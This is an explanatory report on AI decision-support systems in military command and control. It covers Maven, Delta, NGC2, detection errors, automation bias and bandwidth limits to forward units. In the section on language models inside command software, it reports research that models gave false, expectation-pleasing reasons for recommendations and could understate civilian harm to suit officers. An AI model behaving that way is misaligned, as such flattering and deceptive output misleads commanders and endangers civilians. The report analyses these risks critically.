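# AI in Military Command and Control: Automation Bias and Fragile Links Between Headquarters and Forward Units

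## Command and control, and where AI and tablets enter it

Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and equipment a commander uses to learn what is happening, decide what to do, and direct forces. Gen. Christopher LaNeve, vice chief of staff of the US Army, says C2 is "about a commander understanding the fight and acting on it" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot* (McFarlane, Ellis and Evans, 2026) includes what follows the decision, such as passing orders, coordinating units and keeping them moving toward a common goal. Over the last decade, armed forces have added machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and have begun sending its results to tablets and phones at the front.

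### A drone, a headquarters and a gun

The operator of a small reconnaissance drone notices a vehicle under some trees, a few kilometres beyond the front line, but has no weapon that can hit it. The operator reports the vehicle's position, the time and a description to headquarters. If all goes well, headquarters sends a decision some minutes later to a gun crew that has never seen the vehicle.

This report covers the levels of command, which soldiers call echelons, from lowest to highest. The drone operator belongs to a platoon of a few dozen people, which is part of a company of one or two hundred. Several companies make a battalion, and several battalions make a brigade of a few thousand. The levels above the brigade are the division, the corps and the command responsible for a whole theatre of war. The drone team and the gun crew are both forward units, meaning units at or near the fighting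 that rely on radios, satellite terminals and tablets to communicate with everyone else.

Before anyone fires, staff at brigade headquarters must determine whether a reported vehicle belongs to the enemy, a friendly unit or a farmer, and whether another unit has already reported it. They also check for friendly troops or civilians nearby and work out which gun can reach the spot. An officer with the authority to approve the strike then decides. If the officer approves, a small team at an artillery battery converts the map position into a bearing and an elevation, and the crew fires. If the vehicle is going to drive off in ten minutes, all of this has to happen before then.

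The staff answers most of those questions from the common operational picture, the shared map of friendly forces, enemy forces and events that all users are meant to see. The brigade's wall screen and the gun crew's tablet should show the vehicle in the same place, but each copy is only as current as the last update that reached it. The tablet is an edge device, as is any phone, vehicle computer or sensor that receives, shows or processes data away from headquarters. Soldiers now use such devices for serious work such as calculating mortar fire. In June 2026 the US Army moved all its mortar units to an Android app for this purpose, according to SOFX's *Army standardizes smartphone mortar fire control app across all units*. The app replaced two programs from 2003 and 2004 that ran only on particular hardware.

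An AI decision-support system is software that uses machine learning to detect, rank or recommend, but leaves the formal decision to a person. In the example, it might mark the vehicle in the drone's video, match it with earlier reports, place it on a ranked list and propose a gun to fire at it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch such a system, in which every target on the list carries a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. They also point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover such software.

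People can trust this advice too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on machine output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. An officer makes an error of commission by approving fire because the software labels a target "rocket launcher" when the video shows a tractor. Overlooking a real launcher because the software raised no alert is an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is at least as good as the alternative. For example, an officer might ignore a correct label because the software misidentified a truck last week, and trust a hurried glance at the video instead.

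All of this assumes that messages arrive. Communications are degraded when links are jammed, intermittent, slow or absent, which militaries call "denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited". This is normal near the front, and planners have to expect it.

### From paper maps to machine learning

For most of the twentieth century, an observer with binoculars did the job that a drone operator does now, and reported by voice over the radio. A soldier at headquarters plotted the report in grease pencil on a clear sheet over a paper map. Every headquarters kept its own map, and over time the maps came to show different things. The method was slow, but the map could be used without a signal.

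Digital tracking removed part of the labour. From the 1990s, armies fitted vehicles with satellite-navigation receivers and transmitters, so friendly positions appeared on screens without anyone reading them out. Someone still had to enter enemy positions. The US Army began fielding a battlefield network called WIN-T in 2004 to carry the growing traffic, and is still retiring the remaining parts (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*).

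Having more data did not ensure that it was shared. Lawfare recounts how US analysts hunting al-Qaeda kept names in Excel tables and drew connections between people in PowerPoint. In 2011 Drew Cukor, a Marine officer, helped bring a data platform from the company Palantir to Afghanistan, where it gained 250 users in eight weeks. Combining sources on the platform revealed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times. The platform had no AI at that stage. The gain came from putting records side by side, and officials may wrongly credit AI for similar gains in modern systems.

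Machine learning arrived with Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 with Cukor as its founding director. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and the project trained software to flag objects of interest for them. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, concedes in *Written Statement for the Record*, a submission to Congress, that good detections were of little use on their own because analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens and write up the results in slides. The Maven team therefore built the shared workspace around the detections.

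Ukraine also adopted tablets, but from the bottom of the chain of command up. Early in the war that began in 2014, Russian drones, electronic warfare units and artillery worked together so closely that shells could land within fifteen minutes of a detection, according to Cooper's *….and now something entirely different…*. A volunteer group, Army SOS, asked Ukrainian soldiers what they needed and within a few months produced a mapping application for Android tablets.

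### The systems in late 2026

That application is Kropyva ("nettle"), which first spread among artillery units and passes data from front-line tablets to a commander's screen. Militarnyi's *Volunteers to provide 100 Kropyva command and control systems* describes how whole brigades have used it to join reconnaissance, control and artillery in one command centre. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, places it among the three combat systems that Ukrainian forces use most. UNITED24 Media reports that its developers are adding AI to identify Russian tanks, and that they admit Russian hackers have taken information from it.

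Delta is the Ukrainian defence ministry's own system. It combines a live map, encrypted chat and a module for assigning strikes on the map, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025), and it automatically recognises Russian equipment. In August 2025 then defence minister Denys Shmyhal ordered its use at all levels and said it would become "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces, Janes reported. That leaves Kropyva's long-term place unclear, since the two systems share data but are not fully integrated. Shmyhal credited Delta with more than 2,000 destroyed targets a day. The newer daily figure is in the title of the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. Both figures come from the ministry, and a recorded hit may not mean a destroyed target.

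The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the US military's main AI decision-support system. It brings many intelligence feeds onto one map and takes a target from detection to strike order. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a Pentagon official, put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. The official counts do not agree well. In May, Stanley told Congress that the number of users had increased fourfold, but gave a total of just over 50,000. Nobody disputes that the number is growing. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that authorised Marines at every echelon of the designated commands have been able to get accounts since 1 October. The Coast Guard wants the system too, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart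 System* (Harper, 2026).

In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with stable funding and formal testing standards, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who suspected that the rush had left security flaws. Feinberg assigned the system to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which has since become the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's instruction (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

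Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's replacement for its separate artillery, logistics and airspace systems. It rests on a data layer, software that stores, translates and synchronises data so that many applications and units can share them. The Army declared NGC2 ready for wider use in July 2026, after a desert exercise in which heat caused problems for some of the hardware. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division tested it, called it "functional but not optimized". Two corps are now receiving it. III Armored Corps is getting only the network and computing equipment so far, while I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, is due to get the whole system. I Corps would like to finish by the end of fiscal 2027, but *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Congress had not yet approved the money. The Army has requested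 $904 million for that year and given the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion for the data layer.

The Team Awareness Kit (TAK) is a US government map application, best known in its Android version. Team members use it to see one another's positions, mark what they find and exchange messages. It has long been in operational use, and its users include US services, allied forces and civilian emergency responders.

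CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists NATO allies among Maven's users. Germany, whose army had already tried Delta in drone exercises, signed a letter of intent in November 2026 to use and help develop it. Germany will not see Ukraine's combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). Delta's technology chief told Allison (2026), in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*, that more countries are on a waiting list and will also get access to the source code, though the developers expect early foreign users to test the system rather than depend on it. Private firms are also building such systems. In April 2026, the Ukrainian company Antabos presented KRIP-A, a network that runs from reconnaissance through the command post to direct control of howitzers,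 according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026).

China calls its equivalent Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024), citing the Pentagon's report to Congress, describes it as linked command, computing and reconnaissance networks that coordinate firepower quickly and expose an opponent's weaknesses. This is an American account of a Chinese plan, and it contains little information about what Chinese units have today.

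### What the builders promise, and what can go wrong

The builders of these tools argue first that people don't have enough time and attention to review all the data. A drone may well have filmed the vehicle under the trees while nobody was watching its footage. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Cukor has said that before these tools analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. When demonstrating Maven in March, Stanley said that people who stare at screens for sixteen hours get tired and miss things.

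They also promise speed. Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, says the side that senses a target, processes the data and strikes fastest will win. Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later, Stanley gives the improvement as "from weeks to hours", this time for synchronising targeting across the region. The two phrases may describe different tasks, but Stanley defines neither. The number of targets struck also does not show how many were the right ones.

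Army leaders also say that better links let headquarters and units spread out, which makes them harder to destroy. Spreading out matters in a war like Ukraine's, where even a small radio signal can bring a drone within minutes. Users also seem to want the software. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing "because people like it".

CSIS also states that Maven speeds up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgment, but its evidence covers output and staffing, not errors. Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt that human judgment is so easily preserved. The software chooses and ranks the vehicles on the list before the brigade officer sees it. The officer may have no time to check any of them independently, and so may sign every order while deciding very little. The fatigue that Stanley describes in people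 watching video could also affect people checking labels.

The other risk is that units come to depend on an unreliable connection. Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, but CSIS notes that this creates problems for users with limited internet access. Early in Epic Fury, Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Suppliers can be a weak point too. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose Claude model powered Maven's language functions, a senior official admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on another. Whatever the cause, when the link fails, a gun crew's tablet may still show the vehicle under the trees where the last update put it, even if it has since moved.

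## What the AI software does between sensor and commander

A series of separate programs puts the vehicle under the trees on the brigade's map. The first gathers sensor data and the next looks for objects in that data. Later ones merge reports, compare them with records, rank the results and suggest a weapon. Language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary words, now help with several of these jobs. Each program uses the previous one's output, so an early mistake passes to the later programs unless somebody catches it. Maven is the best documented example, though most of what outsiders know about it comes from the Pentagon, Palantir and *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

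### From sensor feeds to a suggested strike

US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many of the sensors use custom formats, and before Maven, analysts sometimes had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. The collection step turns this data into records that other software can read, each with a place and a time. Its typical error is uneven coverage. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that a unit with poor communications may misreport its own position, while one busy sensor can flood the system with data about a single area, which people and software then weigh too heavily. An enemy can also feed in false readings.

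In the next step, detection, a computer-vision model trained on pictures labelled by people takes in a video frame or satellite image and outputs boxes (yellow in Maven), each with a label such as "tank" and a score. Training a single model might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. In a 2025 speech, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, its then head spoke of millions of detections a day.

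A detector can miss an object, misidentify it, or report one that isn't there. Many misidentifications happen because different kinds of object look alike. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), a detector searching for excavators repeatedly flagged ground graders, and 81 per cent of its detections were correct. Because the researchers knew that graders were causing the errors, they could train the detector to recognise them as a separate class, which raised the figure to 91 per cent.

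The drone's detection may be the fourth report of the same vehicle, after a satellite pass an hour ago, a radar detection of movement, and a radio call from roughly that spot. Merging software compares position, time and type, and groups the reports that seem to describe one object. If it splits one vehicle into two, the staff sees a larger enemy force than there is. Merging two vehicles into one makes a target disappear, or attaches a launcher's history to a farmer's truck that it passed on the road. The software can also treat two reports from the same drone video as independent confirmation, which raises confidence without any new evidence.

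The software then looks up the location in the target database, the official record of sites and their military function, which staffs use to plan strikes. This adds what the military believes about the site, for example that a building is a barracks, to what the sensor detected. Any outdated information in the database carries over too. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a preliminary US assessment of the strike on a school in Minab found that intelligence maps had missed the site's conversion from military use. Better image recognition doesn't necessarily prevent such errors, because a detector can outline a building perfectly while the database lists the wrong purpose for it.

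Ranking turns the identified objects into an ordered list. Klare reports that commanders using Maven can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. Somebody has to define importance first, and a program can learn a poor substitute for it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that comes to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Nobody is likely to notice this from the list alone, because a target in 300th place doesn't look like a mistake and nobody has time to read that far.

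The last step is to pair a target with a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The software's suggestion depends on accurate data about friendly forces, and the nearest gun may have moved or run out of shells. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's scenario, a target is about to leave, and the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius than the one first proposed. The system recalculates the expected harm to civilians so that the officer, the commander and a military lawyer can weigh it against letting the target go. That estimate also depends on every earlier step, and it is useless if the building identified as a barracks is actually a clinic.

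### Language models inside command software

Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists a tool for asking questions about uploaded documents, interactive assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and a tool for building new functions without writing code. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with each ally. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

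In an interview, Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson says the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't find the launcher in the video. According to Klare, the combined system can generate target lists, read damage reports after a strike and produce a new list within minutes. The language model therefore influences what a commander looks at first, even though another program found the objects. Because each new list depends on the damage reports, a battery wrongly reported as destroyed may drop off the next list and keep firing.

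Language models can produce fluent but false statements. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models also generated false reasons for their recommendations, which suited the user's expectations but did not reflect how the model had reached its answer. An officer who asks why a site ranks third may get a persuasive paragraph that has little to do with the ranking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that a model may give officers the answers they want, for instance by understating expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Their evidence for this comes from experiments, not from Maven in use.

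By September 2026 the Pentagon had replaced Claude throughout Maven (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he gave no error rates. Having several suppliers protects against losing one, but each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, so an officer can learn little from tests of Claude about how Grok will summarise the same intercepts.

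### Confidence scores, thresholds and false alarms

The score on a detection is usually a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance that the label is right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 detections with that score turn out to be correct. Calibration depends on conditions resembling those in training, including how common each object is. The research dataset in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) has 24 training images for each of 15 types of military vehicle. Equal numbers make it easier to teach a model to tell the vehicles apart, but these types are not equally common on real battlefields.

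The threshold is the score below which the software hides a detection. Lowering it catches more real targets but also produces more false alarms. Commanders should decide where to set it, because the choice depends on whether a missed target or a false alarm is worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, make this point about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike are probably wrong, and they attribute how Israel used the system to the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

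Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. In an invented example, a drone's cameras record 10,000 objects, of which 100 are rocket launchers. The detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 objects. It therefore gives 90 true alarms and 198 false ones, so only 31 per cent of its 288 alarms are right. It also misses ten launchers.

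The same detector has judged 9,792 of the 10,000 objects correctly, which makes it 98 per cent accurate. A detector that never raised an alarm, and so found no launchers, would be 99 per cent accurate. An officer therefore learns little from accuracy alone, and also needs to know the detector's recall, which is the share of real launchers it finds, and its precision, which is the share of its alarms that are right. The table uses invented numbers to show how both change with the setting.

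| Situation | Launchers found | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 of 100 | 198 | 31% |
| Higher threshold: finds 70%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 70 of 100 | 20 | 78% |
| Original detector, but launchers are ten times as common | 900 of 1,000 | 180 | 83% |
| A second, independent detector of equal quality must agree | 81 of 100 | 4 | 95% |
| Unfamiliar terrain: finds 60%, wrongly flags 5% | 60 of 100 | 495 | 11% |

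The third row helps explain an argument that Manson has heard from US planners. They would accept less precise algorithms in a war at sea, in an area that commercial ships had been given time to leave, because almost everything remaining there would be hostile. More of the detector's alarms would be right there, even though the detector itself would be no better. In a city, most of the same software's alarms would be civilians. The fourth row shows the best case for merging data from several sensors. It assumes that the detectors are independent, so a decoy that fools both cancels the benefit.

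Showing a detection as an icon hides much of this uncertainty. Suppose the detector gives the vehicle under the trees a 0.8 chance of being a launcher, and there is a 0.7 chance that an intercepted radio call came from it and a 0.6 chance that it is still there twenty minutes later. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about one in three. On the map, the officer sees a red launcher symbol with a radio report attached, and the gun crew's tablet may show the same symbol. A designer could print the score and the age of the report beside the icon, or draw a doubtful icon with a dashed outline. These additions are tempting to leave out because they would clutter a map with thousands of objects on it. An analyst's approval can also hide doubt, because the next reader may see only that a human confirmed the label.

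### Why detectors do worse on new ground

A detector learns whatever separates one label from another in its training pictures, including features unrelated to the object. If every tank in the pictures stands on sand, the model learns to associate sand with tanks. Engineers call the difference between training data and real conditions domain shift or distribution shift.

Maven models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. The Americans gathered more satellite images, called in Microsoft and Amazon, and retrained the models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks outside Kyiv as training material.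 By May, the 18th Airborne Corps had solved the early problems and was frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukraine, with 70 on some days and 267 on the record day, as Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Domain shift can be repaired if people notice it and have fresh data, skilled engineers and some time.

Soldiers sometimes notice when an algorithm becomes less accurate. Members of the corps told Probasco (2024), for *Building the Tech Coalition*, that they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy fell, which Probasco treats as justified scepticism. A decline is harder to notice when the errors look plausible, such as when a detector confuses two similar armoured vehicles rather than labelling a cloud as a tank.

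Camouflage causes that kind of confusion. In the 2026 dataset of 15 vehicle types, most of the camouflaged vehicles remain clearly visible under branches or netting, but they are hard to tell apart once the distinguishing details are covered. Those pictures are mostly close-ups from the ground, and identification is harder from a drone a few hundred metres up. Infrared cameras help at night but have the same weakness. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large differences between infrared drone datasets in altitude, viewpoint, weather and sensor. Landmine detection from drones and ground robots has the same problem, and *SULAND v2* (2026) lists soil and shadows among the causes.

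One remedy is to generate the missing images. Fang, Jeon and colleagues used generative AI to make labelled aerial images of new places in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025). Their method scored 4 to 23 per cent better on a standard detection measure than training only on the original location. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) applies the same approach to military vehicles in sand, mud and snow. Generated images can cover only conditions that someone thought of, and few people would have thought of a tank without a turret before seeing one.

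An enemy can cause the same problem deliberately with decoys. Armies have long built dummy tanks and mock airbases to fool human observers, and a detector that has never been shown a dummy tank is likely to label it a real one. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) raises the possibility that an enemy could instead insert synthetic satellite pictures into an opponent's image supply. This is still hypothetical, but the fake pictures would enter at the start of the chain, and every later program would process them as genuine data.

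It is hard to say how accurate Maven is today. A week into its first combat trials, its algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that the early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both may be true, because a detector with a high accuracy figure can still be wrong in most of its alarms, as the launcher example shows. In later tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. All these figures are old by the standards of machine learning, and current models are probably better.

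No official has published a newer figure. In a 2025 speech, Whitworth announced that the NGA had accredited two AI models, one of them for Maven, but the improvement he reported was an 80 per cent fall in processing delay over a year. The Pentagon inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* is classified, including its one recommendation. Vincent reports that outside experts have asked the office now in charge of Maven to tell the public more. There are good reasons to keep a detector's weak spots from an enemy, but the secrecy also means that claims about speed circulate without matching claims about error.

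Access to computing power also limits retraining. According to Harper, James Mazol told a September conference that the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres and that computing power is one of its biggest challenges. The NGA has tried a smaller-scale approach, a field kit that can train a model for a unit's particular needs in hours or days instead of months.

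### Twenty people and two thousand

The most widely quoted evidence for Maven's value comes from the same 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that the corps, with Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US campaign in Iraq that began in 2003. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history.

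Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The study covers how the Army developed and bought the software. It deliberately leaves out operational details because Maven was in use, and it does not define "performance" or give error rates for either cell. The two cells also worked under different conditions, which limits the comparison. The corps developed its methods in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, whereas the cell in Iraq faced an enemy that was trying to hide. Communications and sensors had also improved in the twenty years between the two. At least 21 companies worked on the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises to help. It is unclear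 whether the count of 20 people includes any of these engineers.

Later accounts have also enlarged the claim. Whitworth told the 2025 conference that the team had managed to "match and even exceed" the Iraq cell, but he presented no new measurements. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but the hundredfold difference in Probasco's comparison is in the number of staff.

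A large saving in labour is still plausible. Without Maven, Army staffs coordinating artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite data and did much of the work of passing requests and permissions manually. The war in Ukraine provides some support, because the record of 267 points of interest in a day came from real operations, though that figure also measures output rather than correctness. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold gain. If those gains multiply, targeting is fifty times faster, but this is one anonymous official's estimate.

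Army leaders hope to go further and have units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. If 20 people worked on separate targets without a pause, each person would have 72 seconds for each target. That may be plenty for a clear picture of a tank in an open field, but it would not be enough to find out that a building had changed hands.

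### Where *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* draws the line

The title of the 2024 paper by Probasco and colleagues refers to Croesus, the ancient king who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and learned that doing so would destroy a great empire, which turned out to be his own. The researchers don't oppose AI decision-support systems, but they argue that a commander should judge each use by how clearly its purpose is defined, whether the training data support its conclusions, and how people will understand its output.

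The case for narrow tools is that engineers can test them thoroughly. They can do this for a program that works out what a sniper can see from a given rooftop, but not for an all-purpose assistant that identifies units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to drones. The assistant's conversational manner also encourages people to try it on tasks for which nobody has tested it. Maven is a broad system. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

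They are most sceptical about prediction, because some uncertainty remains however much data a system collects. A thousand tosses can show that a coin is fair, but the next toss is still as unpredictable as the first. An enemy's movements tomorrow are similarly uncertain, and the enemy may also be trying to do the unexpected. Weather forecasts work because meteorologists have vast records and understand the physics, yet even these forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. A system built to predict uprisings has at most a few hundred past cases to learn from, and enemies hide their rarest weapons so that nobody can collect examples. In such cases, they argue, traditional intelligence analysis is more useful.

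They suggest an easy change of wording that would help. A screen could state that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators, rather than predict a "90% chance of an uprising". This would prompt the reader to ask how similar those cases were. The screen should also show the number of cases, because nine out of ten is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000.

The paper argues from reasoning and examples rather than an experiment, and some of its claims are more dated than others. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so its specific complaints about their reliability need retesting. The overnight retraining in Ukraine shows that detectors can recover from unfamiliar conditions faster than a reader of the paper might expect. But better models do not make an opponent's free choices predictable or create more records of rare events.

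The paper also warns that a labour-saving system creates pressure to "do more with less", and that a headquarters may cut the staff who would have checked its output. An army that treats the 20-person cell as a staffing target could lose the analysts who notice when snow has made the detections unreliable.

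## How data reach forward tablets: bandwidth, delay and access

The software at headquarters has marked the vehicle under the trees as a launcher and suggested a gun. The gun crew, some kilometres away, does not yet have this information on its tablet. Headquarters also needs regular reports from the crew, because the software cannot suggest a gun without its location. Both kinds of message share the same radios. NGC2 is the easiest system in which to trace these messages, because auditors, reporters and the Army have described its trials in some detail.

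### From headquarters to the tablet and back

*Army Modernization* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, divides NGC2 into four layers. The transport layer consists of the radios, satellite terminals and 5G equipment that move data. The infrastructure layer consists of computers and storage, some in the cloud and some in vehicles. The data layer runs on these computers and supplies data to the fourth layer, the applications that soldiers open.

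The gun's position report starts on a handheld device. A satellite-navigation receiver works out the position, and software puts it into a short message with the time and the unit's identity. Nearby radios form a mesh and can relay each other's messages without a fixed mast. One of them passes the report to a vehicle with a satellite or 5G link, which sends it on to brigade or division. There the data layer converts the report to a common format and publishes it, and every application subscribed to friendly positions receives a copy. According to the manufacturer Anduril, in an account published by ASDNews (2026), a vehicle, a command post or a single soldier can publish and subscribe in this way as a node.

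The AI detection travels in the opposite direction. Headquarters publishes a record containing the label "launcher", a position and a time. The gun crew's tablet has subscribed to targets in its area, so the record goes out by satellite or 5G and then by radio. The tablet stores it, and the map application draws the red symbol from this local copy. The map therefore still works when the radio doesn't, but it can look normal after updates have stopped. The tablet sends an acknowledgement, and the crew reports when it is ready and when it has fired. If the acknowledgement is lost, headquarters cannot tell whether the crew has the new target.

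*Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes a similar path in an exercise in Colorado in May 2026. Every forward observer, a soldier who finds targets for the artillery, had a device with a mesh connection to the division's main system. Software sorted the observers' reports by type and published them to the artillery's map and its fire-control program. An officer then sent the mission to the guns and could follow it to the end. The division commander's armoured vehicle was a "hub" with enough computing power to run applications when the cloud connection was poor, and other vehicles used the applications on it.

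TAK, the US government's map application, needs less infrastructure than NGC2. Devices on the same local network can exchange positions directly, and a server can link groups that are further apart. The two systems also overlap. *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026) describes squads learning the Android version of TAK during an NGC2 exercise. Ukraine's Delta relies more on central servers, which are located abroad and which soldiers reach over the internet, often through a Starlink satellite terminal. This makes it easier to maintain one official version of the map, but users need a connection more often.

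Most of the money requested for NGC2 is for its lower layers. According to GAO, the Army requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026, including $1.74 billion for transport and $1.21 billion for infrastructure. The data layer, which gets most of the publicity, accounted for $140 million, or about 4 per cent. Joe Welch, the official in charge of buying the system, told DefenseScoop that supplying data and applications to higher headquarters is easier than getting the right radios and small computers to the units below (*‘Ready, but not done’*, 2026).

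Until recently the Army was also testing two different data layers. In July 2025 it awarded Anduril and its partners $99.6 million for an eleven-month prototype covering all four layers at the 4th Infantry Division, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). That September it gave Lockheed Martin a second award to build a data layer for the 25th Infantry Division on top of the division's existing radios and computers. The U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) puts that award at $26 million.

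In June 2026 the Army chose a single data baseline for both divisions. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry carry data between the cloud and forward devices. A third company, Raft, supplies registries of available data, tools that convert formats, and a way to share data between separate stores. In DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026), an Anduril manager said the company hoped to finish installing the baseline at the 25th by the end of the year. A common layer spares the two divisions from translating each other's data, but a fault in it could affect both.

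### What fits on a radio net

The users of a radio net share a fixed capacity. In an invented example, 100 units share a net that carries 100 kilobits per second (kbit/s). Each unit sends a position report of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, every ten seconds. Together they use 100 × 8,000 ÷ 10 = 80,000 bits per second, or 80 kbit/s. That leaves 20 kbit/s for everything else. A video stream of 2 megabits per second would need twenty times the capacity of the whole net.

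The table shows how long other items would take to send in the remaining 20 kbit/s.

| Item | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| AI detection as a short record | 1 kilobyte | 0.4 seconds |
| Small picture of the vehicle | 50 kilobytes | 20 seconds |
| Satellite image of the area | 5 megabytes | 33 minutes |
| Live video | 2 Mbit/s | Cannot keep up |

On such a net, the crew would get the label "launcher" almost at once, while the video behind it stayed at headquarters. Someone at brigade could check the video again and see a tractor, but the crew about to fire could not. Sending a small picture with the most important targets would help, and the twenty-second delay may be acceptable.

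The example also understates the load, because it ignores relaying. If half of the reports need one relay on the same channel, the radios send those reports twice and the load rises to 120 kbit/s. The net can't carry that, so messages queue. The backlog grows by 20,000 bits every second and reaches 6 million bits after five minutes. If messages go out in order, a new one then waits a minute, even without link failures or jamming.

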